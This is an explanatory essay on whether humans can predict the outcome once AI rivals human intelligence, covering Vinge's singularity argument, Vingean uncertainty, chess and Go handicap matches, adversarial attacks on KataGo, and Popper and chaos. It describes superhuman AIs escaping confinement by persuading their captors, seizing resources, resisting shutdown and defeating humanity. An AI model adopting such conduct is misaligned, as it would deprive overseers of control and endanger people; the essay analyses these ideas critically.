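# Can anyone predict what happens when a non-human intelligence rivals humans?

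## The claim that prediction fails, and what it could mean

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that nobody can foresee what happens once a non-human intelligence can match or beat humans at most of the tasks by which humans control events, such as research, engineering, trade and persuasion. In practice, this rival intelligence would be an AI system or a population of them. On this view, people can reason from the past to the future as long as humans make the decisions that count, but a rival intelligence would make many of those decisions itself. Writers usually call the point when this happens the technological singularity, after the mathematical term for a place where a function becomes infinite.

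Other writers reply that people can often foresee a result without foreseeing the steps towards it. Both sides cite the rise of humans among the other animals, but they draw opposite lessons from it. They disagree partly because the best-known defender of the claim that prediction fails stated it in weaker and stronger forms without distinguishing them.

### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, and is known only through his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death in 1957, Ulam (1958) recalled one conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which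 human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

Ulam reports this in one sentence, without a date or quotation marks, so it is hard to tell how much of the phrasing is von Neumann's. The sentence is about technology in general and doesn't mention machine minds. It also describes a break in human affairs, which is different from a limit on knowledge, because someone could expect life as we know it to end and still have a fair idea of what would replace it.

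Von Neumann came closer to a claim about what can be known in a 1955 article, "Can We Survive Technology?". In a passage quoted by The Free Press, an American news outlet, he expected the crisis brought on by new technology to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. He wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end, or what would follow. He was therefore willing to forecast the direction of events, and even a date, but not the outcome. His record as a forecaster was uneven. By Ulam's account, he correctly guessed most of the political events leading to the Second World War, but then expected an almost immediate calamity after it that never came.

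### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In that piece, he argued that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition that he compared to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

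The idea began as a difficulty in writing fiction. Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge recounted this in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage reproduced on the online forum LessWrong. He concluded that with such minds "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. The first claim is much weaker than the second, because if new models can be applied, someone can still model something.

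The full argument appeared ten years after the *Omni* piece, in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The reasoning of Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, comes to four steps:

1. Forecasters carry the patterns of the past forward, and those patterns come from a world run by human minds.
2. Technology will soon produce an intelligence greater than the human one.
3. That intelligence will then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent successors at shorter and shorter intervals.
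4. So the patterns of the human period stop being a guide, and people must discard their old models.

Vinge left the first step largely unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. He listed several routes to the second. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that if engineers could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a better one shortly afterwards. Here he relied on the steady growth of computing power, and he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

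The third step borrows an idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would therefore also surpass them at designing machines, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge doubted that it would be, and wrote that such a machine would no more be a tool of humanity than humans are the tools of rabbits.

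To show how large the change would be, Vinge compared it with the evolutionary past. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to survive or fail in the world itself, which in his phrase "acts as its own simulator". Humans can imagine the results of an action and discard bad ideas without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He concluded that machines running such simulations at far higher speed would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

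This comparison supports the third step quite well, because it gives a reason why a change in the kind of mind at work can change the pace of everything else. It supports the fourth step less well. A rabbit cannot foresee what people will do, but a rabbit hardly forecasts anything, whereas humans have language and science. Critics of the comparison stress that difference.

Vinge also made predictions in his 1993 paper, though he said he had only analogies to go on. He wrote that the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail. Humans might become physically extinct, or minds of roughly human ability might serve as components of larger ones. At best, people might live for as long as the universe lasted. Yet in a mid-1990s interview for *Wired*, reproduced in Kelly's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he explained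 the name "singularity" by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, that statement conflicts with a fair part of the paper.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, distinguished the two versions in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007), where he called Vinge's school of thought "Event Horizon". Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a short LessWrong entry by steven0461, presents the strong claim as a proof by contradiction: if you could always predict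 what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, which no human is.

The proof is about predicting what a superintelligence would do, which is different from predicting how things would end for humans. Neither Vinge nor von Neumann drew this distinction, and whether the proof has any bearing on the outcome for humans depends on it.

### Path, outcome and credence

Suppose a traveller in an unfamiliar city asks a taxi driver to take her to the central station. The path is the sequence of turns the driver takes, and the outcome is being at the station. Her credence in a claim is how strongly she believes it, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Because she doesn't know which streets the driver will choose, she might have a credence of less than 0.01 in any particular route, but a credence of 0.95 in reaching the station within the hour.

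These numbers are consistent, because the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. If 200 different routes end at the station in time and each has a probability of 0.00475, then

P(station) = 200 × 0.00475 = 0.95.

The traveller can put the probability of reaching the station at 0.95 because she knows that the driver intends to go there and knows the city. She doesn't need to add up the probabilities of individual routes, which she could not list anyway. If she had not named a destination, she could predict where she would end up no better than how she would get there. The AI literature uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what its actions will achieve. This kind of prediction is harder to make about a rival intelligence, because people disagree about what such a system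 would be aiming at and how anyone would find out.

### What exactly is supposed to be unpredictable

"Nobody can predict what happens" could refer to any of four things:

- when a rival intelligence arrives;
- what it does, which is the path;
- what state humans end up in, which is the outcome;
- what kinds of outcome are possible in the first place.

Vinge's argument has little bearing on when a rival intelligence will arrive. Humans still run the world until then, so the old models should hold, and he was consistent in predicting the date from a hardware trend. Extending that trend past the arrival would have been inconsistent. Yudkowsky makes this point against people who use past growth in computing power to describe the year 2099 while also maintaining that smarter minds make the future unknowable. However, if AI systems gradually take over AI research, the world will stop being wholly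 run by humans some time before the arrival, and the date will become harder to predict too.

The argument that prediction fails is strongest when applied to what the intelligence would do. Campbell's verdict on Vinge's story also applies here, because an author cannot write down the best idea of a character who is smarter than the author.

To conclude that the outcome is unpredictable because the rival intelligence's actions are, Vinge must also assume that the outcome depends delicately on which actions it takes. Not knowing its choices matters little to a forecaster if nearly all of them would leave humans in the same broad state, but it makes the outcome hard to predict if small early differences lead to very different states. Vinge seems to have leaned towards the second view. He compared the people who bring about the singularity to people who set off an avalanche. Small things trigger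 it, early choices can make the result better or worse, and it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. He offered only this comparison, though, and did not argue for the view.

A forecaster who cannot say which outcome will happen may still be able to list the possible ones. A coarse list has three cases, which logically cover everything: humans go extinct, they survive and keep control of their future, or they survive but lose control. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, includes extinction and many of the cases in which humans survive without control. A finer list is harder to make, and Vinge went further than most on this point. He thought the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil, since those ideas assume separate and unchanging minds, and he expected minds that could merge, split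 and grow. Even "humans survive" would then be hard to apply, for instance to people who have turned themselves into something else. But it would be odd to conclude that extinction is unclear too.

### Hard to predict, or impossible

A second ambiguity is whether prediction is hard for now or impossible in principle. It may be hard now because the evidence is thin and the theories are poor, in which case people can work on it, for example by studying the weaker AI systems that already exist. If it is impossible in principle, no amount of evidence or study would let a human forecaster do it. The call for new models in Vinge's 1987 collection fits the milder reading, but the "completely unknowable" of the *Wired* interview fits only the stronger one.

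The proof by contradiction is the main support for the harsher reading, but it establishes little. It shows only that no human could *always* predict a superintelligence's actions. A human might still predict some of them, or give sensible probabilities to the rest, and the proof does not cover whether outcomes can be predicted. It also concerns only the gap between human minds and better ones. Other obstacles to prediction, such as those that prevent accurate long-range weather forecasts, would limit any mind and need a separate argument.

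### An equal or a superior

The phrase "rival intelligence" covers both a system that equals humans and one that far surpasses them. Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* (*Business Standard*, July 2026) that people usually treat human-level ability across the board as a milestone that could come before the singularity, and unlimited self-improvement as a separate event. Vinge treated the two as one in his argument because he thought the step between them was small. He did, however, distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" meant a mind like a human one that merely runs much faster. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in kind, which he illustrated by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living.

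Systems equal to humans could be enough to make human-era trends unreliable, provided there were very many of them and they did much of the world's research. Vinge's case against confinement depends only on speed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, and supposed that over years, as the prisoners experienced time, they would surely talk their way out.

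The claim that humans cannot in principle foresee what the system does holds only if the system is strongly superhuman, with thoughts that no human could ever follow. The comparison with animals also applies only to a mind of this kind. If the system were merely our equal, humans would already be intelligent enough to predict it, even if prediction requires matching its intelligence. People often fail to predict one another's exact words and choices, but they predict elections, prices and their friends' behaviour tolerably well. If the system were merely faster, a human might eventually follow its reasoning, but too late for this to be useful.

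Present AI systems are well ahead of humans in some respects and behind them in others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that AI systems now write software more capably and efficiently than the vast majority of software engineers, have proposed solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, and can increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own (*Import AI 477*, 2026). His position makes him well informed but also gives him a commercial interest in AI. He said that the singularity had begun, but judged that the technology remains under human control, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 (*Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, 2026). Two months earlier, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quoted two University of Sydney professors as saying that AI is hopeless at some tasks any child can do,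 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that it still cannot learn continually.

Clark's lecture is also an example of the muddle. He quoted Vinge's line about discarding models, then told an audience of economists to expect faster science, great wealth and great peril. TVN24 reports that he discussed a forecast in which the American economy grows from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion, and admitted that it sounded absurd. Few people who say that prediction has failed stop predicting, so it is fair to ask which of their predictions are still justified, and whether anyone can foresee the outcome for humans even if nobody can foresee the path.

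The other question is whether people should worry more or less about a catastrophe if nobody can describe how it would happen. Clark included threats that people cannot yet imagine among the dangers of AI. Some listeners will find such threats more alarming than ones that can be described. Others, including the economist Tyler Cowen, regard every specific story of disaster as unlikely. Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI.

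## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't have predicted its exact moves. If they could, they could have played those moves themselves and beaten Kasparov without the machine. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, gives the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play.

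The condition about perfect play excludes games like tic-tac-toe, where anyone who knows the basic strategy already plays as well as possible, so a superior mind has no better moves to surprise them with. The Arbital entry also assumes that the predictor has no machine to help. A reader commenting on the entry objected that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, and so predict every move. That is correct, but the calculations for a single game would take far longer than a lifetime. Vinge's principle is therefore about what people can foresee by their own thinking in the time they have. It also doesn't cover easy cases. If a grandmaster loses a queen and can safely take one back, a beginner can usually predict that they will.

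### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to prove the principle formally. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. Yampolskiy uses the same proof by contradiction as *Event Horizon Thesis* but spells out the middle step, that anyone who can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions can make the same decisions and is therefore as smart as it is. He repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

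The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can match the program's moves by running the copy, without learning any chess. Arbital avoids this problem by ruling out machine aid, but Yampolskiy's proof does not. He could repair it by adding that the person must predict unaided and across every kind of problem. The conclusion would then be true, but it would follow almost directly from the definition of superintelligence.

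Yampolskiy also concedes most of the opposing view by accepting that people can do better than chance and may learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty". He writes that the developers of Deep Blue could foresee only that it would try to win by any means available to it. It did win, so their forecast of the outcome was correct.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts Vinge's principle but denies that it leaves people helpless. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a weak chess player trying to predict a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr G". The weak player can only predict the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same prediction whether Kasparov or Mr G is to move. His belief that Kasparov is better changes his forecast of how the game ends without changing his forecast of any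 single move.

Yudkowsky developed this into a thought experiment. Suppose an amateur is playing Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which it will choose, he can give each of them 5%. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random according to the amateur's probabilities. His forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

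He should also react differently to surprising moves. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, he should suspect that it is good for a reason he missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, he should assume that it is terrible and that the game will end sooner.

This is consistent, even though the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to it, and the amateur gives the same probabilities to the moves of both programs. A smaller game shows why. Suppose the program has ten turns, each with two possible moves. One move keeps a winning position and the other loses it, but the amateur cannot tell which is which. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and he gives each a probability of 1/1,024, whichever program is playing. Only one sequence wins, and he doesn't know which. RandomBlue will play it with probability 1/1,024. Deep Blue is certain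 to play it if it can always tell the good move from the bad one.

The rule about adding up paths still holds, but the amateur doesn't know which path to count. He does know that Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good. On a single turn with moves A and B, he gives probability 1/2 to "A is good and Deep Blue plays A", 1/2 to "B is good and Deep Blue plays B", and zero to the two combinations in which it blunders. For RandomBlue, he gives each of the four combinations 1/4. In both cases the probability of seeing A is 1/2.

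The amateur can be in a state of Vingean uncertainty only because his computing power is limited, as every human's is. The rules of chess determine which move wins, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would work it out and predict that Deep Blue will play it. RandomBlue draws its moves from the forecast, so it would then play the winning move too, and the two programs would no longer differ.

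A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, yet about half of a large number of tosses will be heads. Since a coin is not intelligent, unpredictable steps with a predictable total are not a sign of intelligence. But the coin total is predictable only because tosses average out, and if someone bends the coin, the total shifts and nothing brings it back. We can predict that a driver will reach the station because the driver will take another road if one is closed.

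### The size of the two uncertainties

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single fair coin toss. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the total uncertainty is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

For 20 equally likely moves this comes to log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. Over 40 turns it adds up to about 173 bits, which corresponds to roughly 10⁵² different sequences of moves. A forecast that gives one side a 99% chance of winning, in a game that must end in a win or a loss, leaves

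H = −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

The forecaster is about 2,000 times less uncertain about the outcome than about the path. This ratio slightly overstates his skill, because a question with two possible answers never holds more than one bit of uncertainty, even for someone who knows nothing about chess. His knowledge of the players has removed 0.92 of that bit. He can be nearly certain of the result and still know almost nothing about the moves, because learning who wins can remove at most one of the 173 bits of uncertainty about the path.

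In chess, forecasts like this usually come from the Elo rating system, which gives each player a number based on past results. If the weaker player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%, and a player rated 800 points below has an expected score of 1/101, or about 1%. A draw counts as half a point, so an expected score is not the same as a chance of winning. A player who scores 9% might win one game in eleven and lose the rest, or might draw two in eleven and lose the rest.

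*Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a report from the Vietnamese news site VnExpress, put the best chess programs' Elo ratings above 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen's, the highest of any human, at 2,833. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score a little over 1% of the possible points against them. That figure is rough, because the programs' ratings come mostly from games against one another.

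### What the forecast needs

Yudkowsky's own example is a friend driving him to the airport. As with the taxi ride to the station, he can predict the arrival because he knows the driver's goal and knows the driver can reach it. In a contest, that ability has to be an advantage over the opponent. The contest must also be bounded, so that nothing outside the rules decides it, and the stronger side must start with enough resources for its ability to matter. Recent games of chess and Go have tested all four conditions.

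**Resources.** Chess players have long evened out unequal games by having the stronger side start without a piece. Volunteers have adapted the open-source program Leela Chess Zero to play this way. In May 2025 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played 16 games against a version that started without a knight. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025) reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura won one game, drew two and lost 13. His score of 12.5% puts him about 338 Elo points below the program playing without a knight. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, entirely from draws.

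With more time to think, humans do much better. In January 2025 the 60-year-old grandmaster Joel Benjamin, whose rating of 2,473 is far below Nakamura's, beat Leela 4.5–3.5 at the same handicap, according to VnExpress. He had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move, and the program replied instantly. Kaufman, who helps run the Leela project's handicap games, thought ten minutes plus five seconds a move would give Nakamura an even match.

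A larger test followed in November 2025, when players at a club in Jerusalem, most of them well below grandmaster level, played 31 slow games in which Leela gave up a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the program, 8 draws and 5 losses, which is 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of 155 points. Adding this to the players' average rating of 2,166 gives Leela a rating of 2,321 when it plays without a rook, which matches the figure in the report. The report estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would break even if Leela gave up a rook, and one rated about 2,600 would break even if it gave up a knight.

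Near those break-even points, a forecaster who knows only that Leela is superhuman can't tell who will win. In fast games, the result can be uncertain even with a very large handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) described a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight and still beat most of the grandmasters and international masters who tried it at about three minutes a game. One of the strongest, Jeffery Xiong, finally beat it 20–14. An extra second per move helped the humans a great deal.

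As an example of how superior ability can make up for a material disadvantage, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* supposes that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving a two-stone start. In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone start against KataGo, the strongest Go program, and won 2–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had said before the match that even one win would be a success. KataGo had never lost an unofficial match to a professional with a two-stone start, and some professionals had lost with four, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*.

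Three games are not much evidence. If Shin had a 20% chance in each game, he would still win at least two of the three about 10% of the time. He had also studied the program for months and had more time to play. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网, reports that he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin said that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently at that handicap.

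Forecasts of the result can mislead too. Shin lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Such estimates come from Go programs and apply to games between players as strong as the programs. Shin was weaker, and he lost because of one mistake in a corner.

An overall rating can also hide a weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its best-known method lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attacker won 97.3% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. One member of the team, an amateur, learned the method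 and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that newly trained attackers defeated three attempts to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training, but a new attacker still won 56% of games against the updated program, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender, beat it in 81% of games, although the defender was searching far less deeply than in the previous test. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

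These results don't fit the Elo formula, which places every player on a single line. The attackers play poor Go, and Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the trick. So the attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the attackers. Yudkowsky's side has a fair answer to part of this. In a short story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025), a character called Tessa grants that the single line is a simplification. She says it summarizes many small differences in skill, which mostly favor the same player in the positions likely to come up. The Go attackers win by reaching positions that would otherwise hardly ever come up. Forecasts based on ratings are therefore reliable against ordinary opponents, but much less so against one who has been able to search for a flaw, as the attackers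 did by playing a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked.

Chess programmers choose their program's goal, but even then "it will try to win" can be too simple a prediction. In the Jerusalem games, Leela often allowed an early draw by repetition when the opening went well for the human, because its settings treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50% at the handicap. Weaker players accepted these draws while stronger ones played on, so Leela's performance rating was higher against titled players, at 2,417, than across all 31 games. Shin noticed something similar in KataGo, which didn't take the desperate risks a human might have taken when behind.

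Ratings can't predict results decided by something outside the game. One of the Jerusalem draws, in a game where Leela started without either knight, happened because a computer crashed. Yudkowsky (2015) argues more generally in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. He adds that every game takes place inside the real world, so a tic-tac-toe program that could get onto the internet might pay a bystander to punch its opponent, and perfect play would then no longer guarantee a draw.

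### From the board to the world

None of the four conditions clearly holds for a rival intelligence in the real world. The contest has no fixed rules, and nobody has measured how much extra ability makes up for a given lack of resources. Kaufman and his colleagues can say roughly how much skill a rook is worth, but only after more than a million handicap games. Arbital goes straight from the two-stone Go example to an AI that defeats the world's combined armed forces with a machine for making proteins and a 72-hour head start. A sufficiently capable system might be able to do that, but the Go example doesn't help us judge how capable it would have to be.

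There may also be many AIs of similar ability. Knowing that each is very capable then doesn't help much to predict which will get its way, just as Elo ratings don't help to pick the winner among ten equally rated players. Which AI wins may not matter to humans if they all want things that leave no room for people, but it matters a great deal if some side with humans or if the AIs restrain one another. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom suggested that economics might help to predict some of the behaviour of competing agents.

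The hardest condition to meet is knowing the system's goal. Bostrom thought in that comment that a forecaster might manage this by working out the values of the people who create the first superintelligence, because the system would reshape the world to suit those values. But this works only if the builders can give the system the values they intend. Developers train current AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing a goal into the program, so they cannot look up a system's goal.

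When forecasters don't know an agent's goal, they usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it later. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make steel can both do more if they stay switched on, keep their present goals and acquire energy, money and computers. A forecaster might therefore predict that a rival intelligence will seek resources and resist being shut down, without knowing its final goal. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital applies the same reasoning to a giant alien machine. Someone who saw it collecting and distributing energy efficiently could conclude that it had been designed to do something, without knowing what.

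Yampolskiy's claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals is too strong. An agent with a small, easily finished task would gain little from a power station and would take a risk by trying to seize one. In "Instrumental Divergence" (2025), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more choices open for later. He didn't find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe. A defender can reply that keeping options open often means acquiring resources in practice, and that an AI's desires aren't random, because companies train it to succeed at long, difficult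 tasks. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how companies train AI as well as on instrumental convergence.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's easy call

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest case for predicting the outcome in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that it is hard to predict when a superintelligence will arrive and exactly what it will do, but easy to predict what will happen to humans if someone builds it with anything like present methods. The book includes a story about an AI that escapes and takes over, which they present as an illustration of one possible path, not as a forecast.

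Their argument has three main parts:

- Training gives an AI drives that its developers did not choose and cannot reliably inspect.
- Hardly any such set of drives would be best satisfied by a world with flourishing humans in it, and people would be using resources that the AI could use for something else.
- A system much more capable than humanity would win the resulting conflict.

Vingean uncertainty supports only the last of these. Chess shows that people can predict the winner without predicting the moves if they know that two sides are in conflict and that one is far stronger. It doesn't show that there will be a conflict. The overall forecast needs all three parts to hold, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who gave each part a 90% probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold, would get about 73% for all three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). To reach 97%, each part would need 99%.

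Several critics have therefore concentrated on the goals. In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that it slides from the claim that an AI's goals will be imperfect to the claim that they will be catastrophic. He also thought it assumed too sharp a jump from harmless systems to overwhelmingly powerful ones, and that a gradual increase would let developers learn from the failures of weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued in the book that, however gradual the progress, some system will be the first able to defeat humanity, and methods that worked on systems too weak to try will have to work on that one at the first attempt. This only partly answers the point about learning from failures, since engineers do sometimes carry lessons across such a gap. It doesn't answer the point about imperfect goals, which is about how much harm a small error would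 do.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related objection in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026). He argued that the pessimists treat an AI as pursuing a single narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas researchers find that real models learn a complicated mix of humanlike motives and personas from their training data. His company sells such models, but he still regards AI systems that behave dangerously as a serious risk. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for difficult tasks to make systems more persistent and goal-directed, however mixed their motives are at first, which would make the comparison with a chess program more accurate as AI gets better. But if Amodei is right, the outcome will be harder to predict than they think, because mixed motives don't give a forecaster one clear goal from which to infer it.

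Even a capable system with a clear goal might not achieve it. According to an argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, extra intelligence brings only limited benefits past a certain point, because the environment cannot be predicted far ahead. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because each move has exactly the effect that the rules give it. But in chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless, however intelligent the forecaster is.

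## Limits on prediction that hold for every mind

A far more intelligent weather forecaster still could not say whether it will rain in London a month from today. Limits of this kind apply equally to people predicting a rival intelligence and to that intelligence predicting people. The best-known arguments for these limits come from the philosophy of history, physics and the theory of computation. Each argument proves something, but usually less than people claim.

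### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper used the name "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws from which a social scientist can work out its future course. One of his main examples was Marx, who expected capitalism to break down into socialism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper claimed to have refuted this belief on purely logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

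1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To adapt an example from *Can we predict the future course of history?*, if someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper conceded that this was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere. That proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he expressly included calculating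 machines.

If the proof works, it therefore covers AI systems as well as people, but it applies only to a predictor's own results. A rival intelligence might predict many human discoveries because it had already made them, just as a teacher can say what a pupil will learn next week when the pupil cannot. It might still be unable to state its own discoveries in advance.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's conclusion follows from a definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but that doesn't show that there will be any or that it will matter. The article also mentions that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. In *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences*, Gilbert and a co-author argue that a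 scientific community could even predict its own original acts, at least in the sense of "original" that matters for social change.

A narrower but still useful claim survives these objections. Nobody can state the content of a discovery before anyone has made it, so a forecast that depends on that content is unreliable. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food. McDonough adds that Marx's forecast helped to prevent what it predicted, since capitalists could read his books and change their practices. A published warning about AI could have the same effect.

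Popper left room for other kinds of prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions, but human society isn't isolated or repetitive in this way. Popper also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. Jordan (1963) points out in *Philosophy and Ideology* that forecasters can never be sure they have considered all of those conditions.

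This is a reason for caution about trends, but they can still be useful. For decades, engineers correctly expected computing to get cheaper without knowing which inventions would make it so. Physical constraints are a safer basis for prediction. A forecaster can rely on the fact that no power station will deliver more energy than it takes in, whatever its design.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like the present ones. Popper allowed conditional predictions of this kind. The discovery of a much safer method wouldn't make the forecast wrong, because the forecast doesn't cover that method. A follower of Popper could still object that scientific predictions of this kind rest on tested laws, and nobody has tested a law about superintelligences.

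### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, the intelligence would still have to measure where everything is, and no measurement is perfect. A small error at the start stays small in many systems, but in a chaotic system it grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

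An initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after a time t. Setting this equal to Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

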